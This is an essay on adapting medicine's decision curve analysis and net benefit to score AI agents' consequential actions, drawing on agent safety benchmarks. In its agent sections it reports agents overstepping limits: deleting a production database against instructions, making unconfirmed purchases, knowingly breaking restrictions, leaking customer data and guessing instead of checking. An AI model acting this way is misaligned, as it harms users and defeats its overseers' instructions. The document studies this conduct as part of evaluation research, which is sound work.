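# Evaluating AI agents' consequential decisions with decision curve analysis

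## How decision curves work in medicine

Decision curve analysis is a method from clinical statistics for judging a prediction model or diagnostic test by what happens when doctors act on it. It counts the patients who rightly receive treatment under the model, subtracts a weighted count of those who receive it wrongly, and repeats the calculation over a range of weights. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it in *Decision curve analysis*, using models for prostate cancer. According to Millard (2025), it now appears to be the main method for assessing whether a health prediction model is clinically useful. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a PubMed search for the term returned more than 3,400 results for 2022.

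Most of the arithmetic behind decision curves also applies outside medicine. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, also has to decide whether to act, such as when it moves money or deletes files. A wrong transfer may do far more harm than a right one does good, and a single success rate ignores that difference. Whether decision curves would score such agents better depends on what the curves measure and assume, which is easiest to see in medicine.

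### The biopsy problem

Men with a high blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) have a higher risk of aggressive prostate cancer, and doctors often refer them for a biopsy. Most of these men have no cancer, or only a low-grade tumour that needs no treatment, and the biopsy is unpleasant and can cause infection. Researchers have therefore looked for a second test to narrow down who needs a biopsy.

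Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, illustrate the problem with invented figures for 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Biopsying every man finds all 25 cancers but results in 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, and biopsying only those 72 finds 22 cancers and results in 50 unnecessary biopsies. Using the marker therefore spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers. The counts alone can't determine whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to biopsy a man who has none.

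### The threshold probability

Consider one patient whose probability of disease is p. Let B be the benefit of treating him if he has the disease, and H the harm of treating him if he does not, each measured against leaving him untreated. (In the example, "treatment" is the biopsy.) The expected gain from treatment is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)H, so treatment is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)H.

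The two sides are equal at one particular probability, the threshold probability t:

t/(1 − t) = H/B, or equivalently t = H/(H + B).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) give the derivation in this form in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. The harm-to-benefit ratio, w = H/B, equals the odds at the threshold t, so w can be calculated from t, and t from w.

This is useful because doctors can often name a threshold even when they can't put a number on B or H. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. Finding that cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, so w is 1/9. A colleague who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 5% and a w of 1/19. A threshold of 50% would mean that an unnecessary biopsy is as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients believe.

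The threshold already takes into account how effective the treatment is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. If the two events are equally bad, the benefit and harm are equal at this level of risk, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug instead cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

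### Net benefit

Now apply some rule for treatment to N patients. The true positives (TP) are the patients who receive treatment and have the disease, and each gains B. The false positives (FP) receive treatment without having the disease, and each loses H. Patients who go untreated score nothing, because their condition is the baseline for both B and H. The total is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by N gives an average per patient, and dividing by B removes the unit that nobody knows how to measure. What remains is the net benefit:

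NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The first term is the share of all patients who have cancer and are treated under the rule, the true positives. The second is the share who are treated but don't have cancer, multiplied by w to express their harm in units of true positives. Missed cancers have no separate term because each one already lowers the first term by reducing the number of true positives.

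Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.164 is equivalent to biopsying 164 men in every 1,000 and finding high-grade cancer in all 164.

Two simple policies serve as references. Treating no one has no true positives and no false positives, so its net benefit is zero at every threshold. If a share π of the patients has the disease, treating everyone gives

NB = π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t).

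This line starts at π when t is zero, falls as t rises, crosses zero at t = π, and keeps falling without limit. A perfect model would score π at every threshold, since it would treat every case and nobody else. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve lies above both reference lines there.

The formula gives these results for the 100 men. Vickers and colleagues calculate the rows for 5% and 10%, and the other rows follow from the same counts.

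| Threshold t | w | Biopsy every man | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 21.1% | 19.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 16.7% | 16.4% | 0 |
| 10.7% | 0.120 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 35% | 0.538 | −15.4% | −4.9% | 0 |

The preference switches from biopsying everyone to using the marker where the three missed cancers weigh the same as the 25 avoided biopsies. At that point 3 = 25w, so w = 0.12 and t is about 11%. This threshold equals the cancer risk among the 28 men who test negative (three of 28, or 10.7%), because they are the only men whose decision the marker changes. Someone who thinks a 10.7% risk justifies a biopsy should biopsy these men too, and so ignore the marker. Of the 72 men who test positive, 22 (30.6%) have cancer, and someone who requires a higher risk than that should biopsy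 nobody. The marker is useful only to people whose threshold lies between these two figures.

Testing for the marker may also be harmful or costly. To account for this, the investigator decides how many tests, at most, would be worth doing to find one cancer if the test were perfect, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. For a magnetic resonance scan, Vickers and colleagues suggest about 30, which lowers the net benefit by 0.033. That would be enough to eliminate the marker's advantage at a threshold of 20%.

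### Drawing the curve

A blood marker with a single cut-off gives the same 72 positive results whatever the threshold. A statistical model is different, because it gives each patient a probability, and someone has to decide which probabilities are high enough. Here the threshold does two jobs at once. It fixes which patients receive treatment, and it fixes how heavily the false positives count. The procedure in the 2016 article is short:

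1. Choose a threshold t.
2. Among the patients whose predicted probability is t or more, count those who have the disease and those who do not.
3. Put the two counts into the formula.
4. Repeat for a range of reasonable thresholds.
5. Do the same for every competing model or test, for treating everyone and for treating no one.

The decision curve is the plot of the results, with t along the bottom and net benefit up the side. At any t, the policy with the highest line is the best one for people who hold that threshold. (Researchers can also start from treating everyone and credit a model with the treatments it avoids, which leaves the ranking of the models unchanged.)

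The range of thresholds has to come from outside the data, so in the article a urologist reasons it out. His own threshold is about 10%, and he can imagine colleagues going down to 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men. Some older patients might want a biopsy only at a risk of 15% or more, but he can hardly imagine anyone refusing one at more than 20%. The plot therefore runs to 20%, and the range that matters is 5% to 20%. Using the marker does worse than biopsying every man at the lower thresholds in that range and better at the higher ones. A second, hypothetical statistical model does better than every alternative across the whole range. Investigators hope for this result because then nobody has to agree on the exact threshold.

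Decision curves sometimes show that a model already in use performs poorly. When researchers compared two models of cardiovascular risk on British patients, the newer one, QRISK, had the higher net benefit. The well-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, so doctors using it there would have done at least as well by treating no one.

A decision curve assumes that people follow the rule. If an anxious doctor recommends a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low, the curve describes a policy that the doctor isn't following.

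### Why accuracy cannot settle the choice

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients with a positive result, and specificity is the share of healthy patients with a negative one. The marker has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 33%. Biopsying every man is equivalent to using a test with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. Each option is better on one measure, and neither measure accounts for how harmful it is to miss a disease or do an unnecessary biopsy. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) ask whether doctors should switch to a test that gains 10% in specificity but loses 5% in sensitivity, which can't be answered without considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

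Statisticians often combine sensitivity and specificity using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For a test with one cut-off, the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.61 for the marker and 0.50 for biopsying every man. The marker has the larger area whatever a man's threshold is, even though it is the worse choice for the man with a threshold of 5%.

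The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, has the same defect. Multiplied by the prevalence π, it equals the net benefit at t = π. The index therefore does contain a harm-to-benefit ratio, but that ratio comes from how common the disease is, which has no bearing on how unpleasant a biopsy is. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years, using 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 1,403 of whom died of it in that time. The cut-off that maximised the Youden index was 0.306. When they kept that cut-off and computed its net benefit for people with other thresholds, it quickly fell below that of one or other of the reference policies as the threshold moved away from 0.306.

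The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, does not solve this problem either, though it rewards good calibration. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* reports that for rare diseases the score favours a highly specific test even where doctors need a sensitive one.

Measures of accuracy can also conflict. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers et al., 2023) describes two models for predicting the result of a prostate biopsy. One had the larger area under the curve (0.67 against 0.61), but its predicted probabilities were somewhat off, so it was unclear from these measures which model to prefer. The decision curves showed that neither model did better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%, so the choice between the models didn't matter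 for patients with lower thresholds.

### Why miscalibration lowers net benefit

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease. The area under the ROC curve does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, which stays the same if every predicted risk is doubled. Calibration does affect net benefit, because the decision to treat depends on how the stated probability compares with t.

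*Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the benefits and harms of treatment imply a threshold of 6%, and the model's risk estimates are twice the true risk. Patients with an estimated risk between 6% and 12% will then receive treatment, although their true risk is between 3% and 6%. Among 1,000 such patients with a true risk of 4.5%, treatment helps 45 and harms 955. At a threshold of 6%, those 955 false positives weigh as much as 61 true positives, so treating the group results in a net loss equivalent to 16 true positives. A model that underestimates risk leaves untreated some patients who would have benefited on average.

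Treating a group with true risk r adds r − (1 − r)w per patient to the total, which is positive exactly when r is above t. A calibrated model used at threshold t therefore treats every group that raises the total and none that lower it. Distorting the model's probabilities can only reduce the total, by adding a group that lowers it or dropping one that raises it, or leave the total unchanged.

The loss can be large enough to make a respectable model useless. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021), a web article from the biostatistics department at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, examines a risk calculator for high-grade prostate cancer with an area under the curve of 0.735. The calculator badly underestimated risk at low probabilities, and its net benefit was lower than that of biopsying every man over much of the range of thresholds.

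### What was new in 2006

Most of the parts of decision curve analysis are old. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, and 96.6% of them were correct. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that a critic soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Later that year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which included a formula for the average profit per prediction: the number of true positives times the profit from each, minus the number of false positives times the loss from each, all divided by the number of predictions. Dividing this average by the profit from one true positive gives net benefit.

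Finley's forecasts look better by this measure. He predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and missed another 23. By the modern formula, his forecasts were better than either never warning or always warning for anyone with a threshold between about 0.9% and 28%. Many people in the path of a tornado surely had thresholds in that range.

The threshold came from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. They calculated that probability from four utilities, one for each combination of treatment and disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their result as t = 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above rearranged.

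Peirce's formula needs a profit and a loss, which are hard to specify in medicine, and a full decision analysis needs data on costs and preferences that studies of prediction models do not usually collect. Vickers and Elkin saw that the threshold probability at which a patient would accept treatment determines the ratio between profit and loss, and that the same threshold can turn a model's probabilities into decisions. An investigator could then vary the threshold and plot the result using only the predictions and outcomes. Their example was a surgeon's decision whether to remove the seminal vesicles, two small glands beside the prostate, when cancer might have spread into them. Later papers added missing methods, including confidence intervals and corrections for models tested on the data used to build them.

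### One ratio in place of four utilities

One objection to decision curve analysis is that a single ratio is too crude. An unnecessary biopsy may be merely uncomfortable or may end in sepsis, and finding a cancer leads to surgery or radiotherapy, which have lasting effects. In a traditional decision analysis, analysts draw a tree of the possible outcomes and give each one a utility. Decision curve analysis seems to leave out that information.

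The web article from Memorial Sloan Kettering tests this by doing the analysis both ways on the same patients. It gives a utility of 1 to a man without high-grade cancer who has no biopsy, 0.95 to an unnecessary biopsy, 0.8 to a cancer found and 0.35 to a cancer missed. The benefit of a biopsy for a man with cancer is then 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, and the harm for a man without it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The ratio is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. (The article prints this ratio upside down, as a reader remarked in the comments, but arrives at the correct threshold.)

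With these utilities, the expected utility is 0.9161 if every man has a biopsy and 0.8529 if no one does. Dividing the difference, 0.0632, by the benefit of 0.45 gives 0.14. The net benefit formula gives the same result at a threshold of 10%.

The agreement is expected because no policy can change who has cancer, so the comparison between policies depends only on how much a biopsy changes the utility for a man with cancer and for a man without it. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so only the ratio of these two differences matters. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states that an analysis with four utilities is exactly the same as one with a single threshold.

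The two methods disagree only when the threshold does not match the utilities. At a threshold of 25%, the decision curve ranks the risk calculator above a biopsy for every man, while the expected utilities rank it below. But these utilities imply a threshold of 10%, so they give no reason to use 25%. Unlike a decision curve, a traditional analysis allows this inconsistency, which the Memorial Sloan Kettering researchers consider an advantage of the curve.

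This answers the objection for four outcomes, but with more outcomes the answer depends on an assumption. The same article mentions a tree with 12 outcomes, which separates low-grade cancer from no cancer and includes minor and major complications. One ratio can still represent all 12 if B and H are averages over the possible outcomes, but only if those averages are the same for patients at high and low predicted risk. Kerr and colleagues explicitly assume that every patient with the disease has the same expected benefit and every patient without it has the same expected harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the utilities can overlap. If the "disease" is a recurrent blood clot that the treatment is meant to prevent, the clot can be counted twice, once as a probability and once as a loss of utility.

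The assumption of equal benefit and harm can fail badly without this being visible in the plot. Kerr and colleagues construct two models whose decision curves nearly coincide for a population made up of two groups, one with a threshold of 0.4 and the other with a threshold of 0.6. For the first model, the population curve gives the correct net benefit for both groups, 0.202 at 0.4 and 0.140 at 0.6. For the second model, it gives 0.196 and 0.134, but the true values are 0.143 and 0.191. The first model is therefore better for the group with the 0.4 threshold and the second is better for the other group, but only a separate curve for each group would show this.

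## What agent benchmarks report and the case for net benefit

The language model in an AI agent works with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. It reads a request, then repeatedly picks a tool and looks at the result until it stops. Most of these steps only gather information. A step that changes the state of the world, such as making a payment or deleting a file, is called a commit action. Like a biopsy, a commit action can help or harm depending on whether it is the right choice, and the agent can choose not to take it.

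Agents have already caused this kind of harm. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and notes that the agents had seemed capable in internal assessments.

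### What the benchmarks measure

Most agent benchmarks report task success, the share of tasks that the agent completes. A program typically compares the final state of a simulated environment with the correct one. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that such a program can't distinguish a lucky guess from careful work. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looks it up.

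Task success also gives very different failures the same score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. They write that evaluations rarely detect or penalise such actions. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the same project observed that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

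Some benchmarks therefore also count violations. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office software, reports task success on 20 ordinary tasks and the rate of unsafe actions on 24 safety tasks. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score if only violations are counted. In one setup, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took no unsafe actions but completed none of the ordinary tasks. With additional instructions, it completed 39% of them, and its unsafe action rate rose to 23%.

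Safe success counts a task only if the agent completes it without doing damage. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) builds 45 riskier versions of 40 desktop tasks that its agent could already do. Each version keeps the original instruction but adds something to the computer that the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user wants to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that a careless agent would delete with it.

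The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 62.2% of these tasks safely and the other 37.8% unsafely. The researchers then added a guardrail, a second model that inspects each action beforehand and can block it. Safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the remaining 4.4% of runs ended because the guardrail kept blocking the agent. The guardrail turned one previously unsafe run into a safe one and halted two others, one previously unsafe and one previously safe.

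Agents can behave differently each time they run, so some benchmarks repeat each task and report the share of tasks that the agent gets right on every attempt. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses 110 ordinary office requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a performance improvement plan. The agent may book the meeting but should not reveal its purpose on a calendar that the whole company can read. An attempt passes if the agent completes the task safely or defers to the user before doing anything unsafe.

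GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. If one safe attempt in five is enough, DeepSeek moves ahead of Gemini, 51.8% to 46.4%. These rates don't apply to everyday office work, because the researchers selected tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. GPT-6 Astra found the relevant restriction and broke it anyway in half of the 30 tasks it failed.

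The all-five score doesn't provide the counts that net benefit needs. An agent that fails 30 tasks could have made from 30 to 150 unsafe attempts out of 550. An agent that deferred every time would score 100%, since deferral passes. Li and colleagues chose this rule to measure how well agents avoid harm, and they say that the score does not measure completion.

### Measuring reliability separately

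Rabanser and colleagues replace the single score with twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent behaves the same way on each run, and robustness measures whether it copes with reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

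Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many were sensitive to rewording. Their stated confidence grew closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it did not get better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

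For the safety score, a language model judges which rules the agent broke and how serious each violation was. A task with a violation receives a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, for low, medium or high severity. The score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The researchers give an invented example to explain why severity matters. Two file-managing agents both complete 80% of their tasks, but nobody would consider them interchangeable. The first sometimes misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to correct. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

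### The argument for net benefit

The case for scoring agents by net benefit can be set out in four steps:

1. Errors differ in cost.
2. A success rate or composite score fixes an exchange rate between benefit and harm without stating it.
3. Users differ in the exchange rate they would accept.
4. Benchmarks should therefore show results over a range of rates.

When an agent can delete files, some errors do more harm than others. Net benefit doesn't automatically capture this difference, because it applies one weight, w, to every wrong action. If every failed task counted as a wrong action, the two file-managing agents would have the same net benefit as well as the same accuracy. The grader therefore has to separate failures that do damage from failures that achieve nothing.

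Suppose each agent did 100 tasks, and only the second agent's three destructive errors count as wrong actions. The first agent has a net benefit of 0.80, and the second has 0.80 − 0.03w, where w is the harm of a destructive error divided by the benefit of a completed task. If w is 10, the second agent's net benefit is 0.50. If w is more than about 27, people would be better off without that agent.

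### Hidden exchange rates

Each of the usual scores corresponds to some value of w. In the OSGuard results, the verdict on the guardrail changes with the score used. In the counts below, which follow from the published percentages, a safe completion is a right action and an unsafe completion is a wrong one.

| Score | Implied w | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, safely or not | −1 | 45/45 = 100% | 43/45 = 95.6% |
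| Safe success | 0 | 28/45 = 62.2% | 28/45 = 62.2% |
| Net benefit at w = 1 | 1 | (28 − 17)/45 = 24.4% | (28 − 15)/45 = 28.9% |
| Net benefit at w = 2 | 2 | (28 − 34)/45 = −13.3% | (28 − 30)/45 = −4.4% |
| No unsafe completion | No finite value | 28/45 = 62.2% | 30/45 = 66.7% |

Ordinary task success counts safe and unsafe completions equally, so the guardrail appears to make the agent worse. Safe success scores an unsafe completion as zero, the same as a halted run, so the guardrail appears to make no difference. At any positive w the guardrail helps, although the gain comes from two of the 45 tasks. At w = 2, both versions of the agent do worse than never acting, which has a net benefit of zero. However, these tasks were designed to be hazardous, and the agent might well be worth using on ordinary ones.

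Other benchmarks mix should-act tasks, on which carrying out the request is right, with should-abstain tasks, on which it is wrong, and report the overall accuracy. Let q be the share of should-abstain tasks, and suppose that the agent either acts correctly or abstains on the rest. With TP right actions and FP wrong ones among N tasks,

accuracy = TP/N + (q − FP/N) = q + (TP − FP)/N.

Accuracy equals net benefit at w = 1 plus a constant, so ranking agents by accuracy assumes a threshold of 50%. At that threshold, acting is worthwhile whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, a standard few people would accept for an agent that transfers their money.

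The exchange rate also determines whether an agent should guess. Under a success rate, an agent with probability p of being right scores p on average if it acts and zero if it abstains, so it should always act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive compliance bias. Under net benefit, acting raises its expected score only when p is above the threshold t.

Composite scores can hide how they weigh one kind of error against another. The severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues chose make one high-severity violation equal to four low-severity ones. If the judge rated deleting a shared document as high severity and misplacing a file as low, an agent that deleted a document in one task out of 100 would have the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent that misplaced a file in four. The weights are visible, but many users wouldn't agree with them. Small scoring rules can also matter.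 In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the ranking of 17 models changes with the credit given for abstaining silently.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. Its agents analyse factory data and must check at each stage whether the next analysis is valid, for instance whether a measuring instrument is accurate enough. Each case where the agent should stop is paired with one where the data differ and it should continue. Across 13 models, the agents decided correctly in 92% of the paired cases where they should continue, but in only 19% of the cases where they should stop.

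The researchers then told the agents that stopping could count as completing the task. For the top-ranked agent, correct decisions to stop rose from 23% to 79%, while correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The agent should have stopped in 52 cases and continued in 248, so the new instructions led to about 29 fewer invalid analyses and 37 fewer correct continuations. If failing to continue correctly only loses a benefit, the new instructions are better when w is above 37/29, or about 1.3, and worse when it is below. This break-even value corresponds to a threshold of about 56%, and it would be higher in a factory where fewer checks fail.

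The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of four measures, lowered for violated statistical assumptions and set to zero if the agent opens data it should not have. The top agent's score rose from 0.662 to 0.717 when it had permission to stop, but the score doesn't show that the choice between the two sets of instructions depends on how bad an invalid analysis is. Someone who considers one a minor nuisance would still have reason to prefer the original instructions.

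The form of the penalty doesn't always matter this much. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares a benchmark score that drops to zero after a critical error with a utility that applies a linear penalty. A selector that chose perfectly under the linear penalty achieved 91.5% of the improvement possible under the benchmark score. This result supports calculating how much a ranking depends on w before arguing about what value w should have.

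### Whose exchange rate

Researchers can state the rate at which they weigh wrong outcomes against correct ones instead of leaving it hidden. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), which examines when to intervene in an agent's work, uses a score close to net benefit. A correct outcome earns 1, a wrong one loses w, and quitting earns nothing, with small deductions for interventions and steps. The paper sets w to 1 for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and to 0.5 for two sets of questions. These values correspond to thresholds of 50% and 33%. Readers who accept the stated rate can use the result to choose an option, but readers who would set a different rate can't tell from it which option would suit them.

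Users probably differ in how they weigh an agent's failures against its successes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it runs unattended. A deleted file also does less harm when there is a backup. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) shows that the best agent can depend on the exchange rate between running costs and success. Among four agents, the best switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini once a dollar of running costs counts as much as about five percentage points of success. This rate doesn't account for the harm an agent does, though, and none of these works measures what people would accept for a wrong payment or a lost file.

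A company that uses one agent for one job may need the result at only one rate. The argument for reporting a range of rates is stronger for public benchmarks, whose readers have different jobs in mind. That argument also assumes that the user is entitled to choose the rate, which isn't always true. When an agent reveals a performance plan on a shared calendar, the employee suffers and the manager who made the request may not, so the manager's own tolerance for mistakes is a poor guide to w.

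### Separate scores or a combined one

Many researchers would report safety and success separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, recommends reporting the frequency, severity and conditions of harmful behaviour instead of a single aggregate safety score. Readers can see what went wrong from separate scores but not from a single number.

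Separate scores are also sufficient when one option is better on every score that matters to the reader. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an action and can block it. On digital office tasks, the strictest version raised the safety score of Gemini-3.7-Flash from 69.5 to 72.2 and left task completion almost unchanged, at about 88. A reader who doesn't mind the extra computation can choose it without deciding how much completion a point of safety is worth. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the same guardrail raised safety by 5.8 points and lowered completion by 4.7. The reader then has to judge by intuition whether the gain is worth the loss, because the two scores don't specify how to weigh one against the other.

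*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports separate rates and a combined utility for several rules that select an agent's tools. One rule succeeded on 57.8% of tasks and acted unsafely on 0.50%. A more cautious version abstained far more often, which cut success to 37.8%, but its unsafe rate was slightly higher, at 0.62%. Because the cautious version did worse on both rates, no positive value of w could justify choosing it.

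A simpler rule had a success rate of 55.9% and no unsafe actions. Its success rate is 1.84 percentage points lower and its rate of unsafe actions is 0.50 points lower, so it has the higher net benefit if w is above about 3.7. The published utility, which also includes running costs, ranks it lower (0.456 against 0.512). A reader worried about unsafe actions might well choose it anyway, and can calculate the break-even w only because the two rates are reported separately.

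The argument for separate scores is therefore a good reason to publish the counts of right and wrong actions, but it doesn't rule out drawing a decision curve from them. The curve also shows the weight at which the preferred agent changes and compares each agent with not using one. Both counts need to come from the same set of tasks, or from sets combined at a stated base rate. *ClawsBench* measures success on one set of tasks and unsafe actions on another, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give a net benefit.

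### Decision curves in agent evaluation so far

No agent benchmark appears to have published decision curves for agents' own choices to act. The nearest work is in medicine, where *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the treatment threshold to examine whether language models adjust their decisions when errors become more or less harmful. It studies models that classify patients' risk, not agents that carry out actions.

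Fan and colleagues include net benefit among their measures of clinical usefulness, but they limit decision curves to cases where a predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action, such as further testing, treatment or triage. They advise against using the curves as a general measure for free-text answers, open-ended dialogue or unconstrained tool use over many steps.

This limit makes sense for a long, open-ended task, which may have no single action to grade and no single probability to compare with a threshold. It matters less for a narrow commit action such as issuing a refund, which an evaluator can judge right or wrong. Net benefit does not require a probability, and the blood marker in the biopsy example did not provide one. A probability is necessary when the agent's decisions are supposed to change with the threshold.

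Some medical agents already record probabilities. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, which assigns a probability to each option, restricts the agent to a predefined set of actions and leaves a clinician to approve, modify or reject the proposed order. If one of those actions depends on a patient's risk of a particular outcome, the system would meet the condition that Fan and colleagues set. It has so far been evaluated only retrospectively, so we don't yet know how clinicians would use those probabilities in practice.

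## Defining the decision, the outcomes and the reference policies

In a clinical decision curve, each patient is one case, the doctor either treats or doesn't, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. An agent's work doesn't divide as neatly into cases and outcomes, so before calculating its net benefit, evaluators have to decide what counts as one case, what each outcome is worth, and what to compare the agent with.

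For example, in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, an airline's customer service agent may offer a certificate for $100 per passenger to customers who complain about a cancelled flight, but only if they have silver or gold status, have travel insurance or fly business class. A gold member's request is therefore a should-act task. The same request from a regular member in economy class without insurance is a should-abstain task, because the policy forbids the payment.

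### One task or one commit action

Benchmarks grade whole tasks, but one task can contain several decisions, so a task-level score can hide differences between agents. In a test from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a customer asks for returns, an exchange and refunds for five items in one order, and the agent has to apply the store's policy to each item. If an agent handles four items correctly and wrongly refunds the fifth, a task-level count records one wrong act and no correct ones, which is the same score an agent receives for getting all five wrong.

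A grader that checks only the final result also misses rules that the agent broke along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model to check runs that τ-bench had graded as successes. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27% to 78% of these successes contained a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or misinforming the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect τ²-Bench score broke at least one procedural rule. Many of these violations are trivial. A common one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the result. An evaluator who counted every violation as a wrong act would give that slip the same weight as a wrong payment.

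The alternative is to treat each commit action as a case. Benchmarks often make these actions easy to find. τ²-Bench separates the tools that only read data from those that change it, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses this split to find each change automatically. *AgentAbstain* sorts its 541 tools into 246 that look things up, 119 that check a condition and 176 that commit.

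However, a log of commit actions shows only what the agent did, so it omits needless abstentions, such as a payment that the agent should have made but never attempted. Agents also take different numbers of actions, so dividing by that number would give each agent its own denominator. The evaluator therefore has to list the decisions in advance (five for the returns request) and grade every agent on the same list. The correct answers may depend on what the agent finds out. In one version of the returns task, the policy turns out to allow 45 days for a return instead of 30, which makes one more item refundable.

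Some actions also have to stay together. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that cancelled a flight before checking whether the customer could get a seat on another one, and so left the customer with neither. The customer had asked for the cancellation, so grading it alone might count it as right. (Longer sequences raise further problems.)

An agent can also cause harm without changing any data. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a shop's agent that let a customer switch identity mid-conversation and then disclosed the order details of the person the customer now claimed to be. Cao and colleagues treat messages as a separate kind of action from reading and writing data. An evaluator could also count disclosing private data or promising money as a commit action.

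For the airline agent, one payment decision is a sensible unit. Each request in the example involves a single payment, so each task contains one decision.

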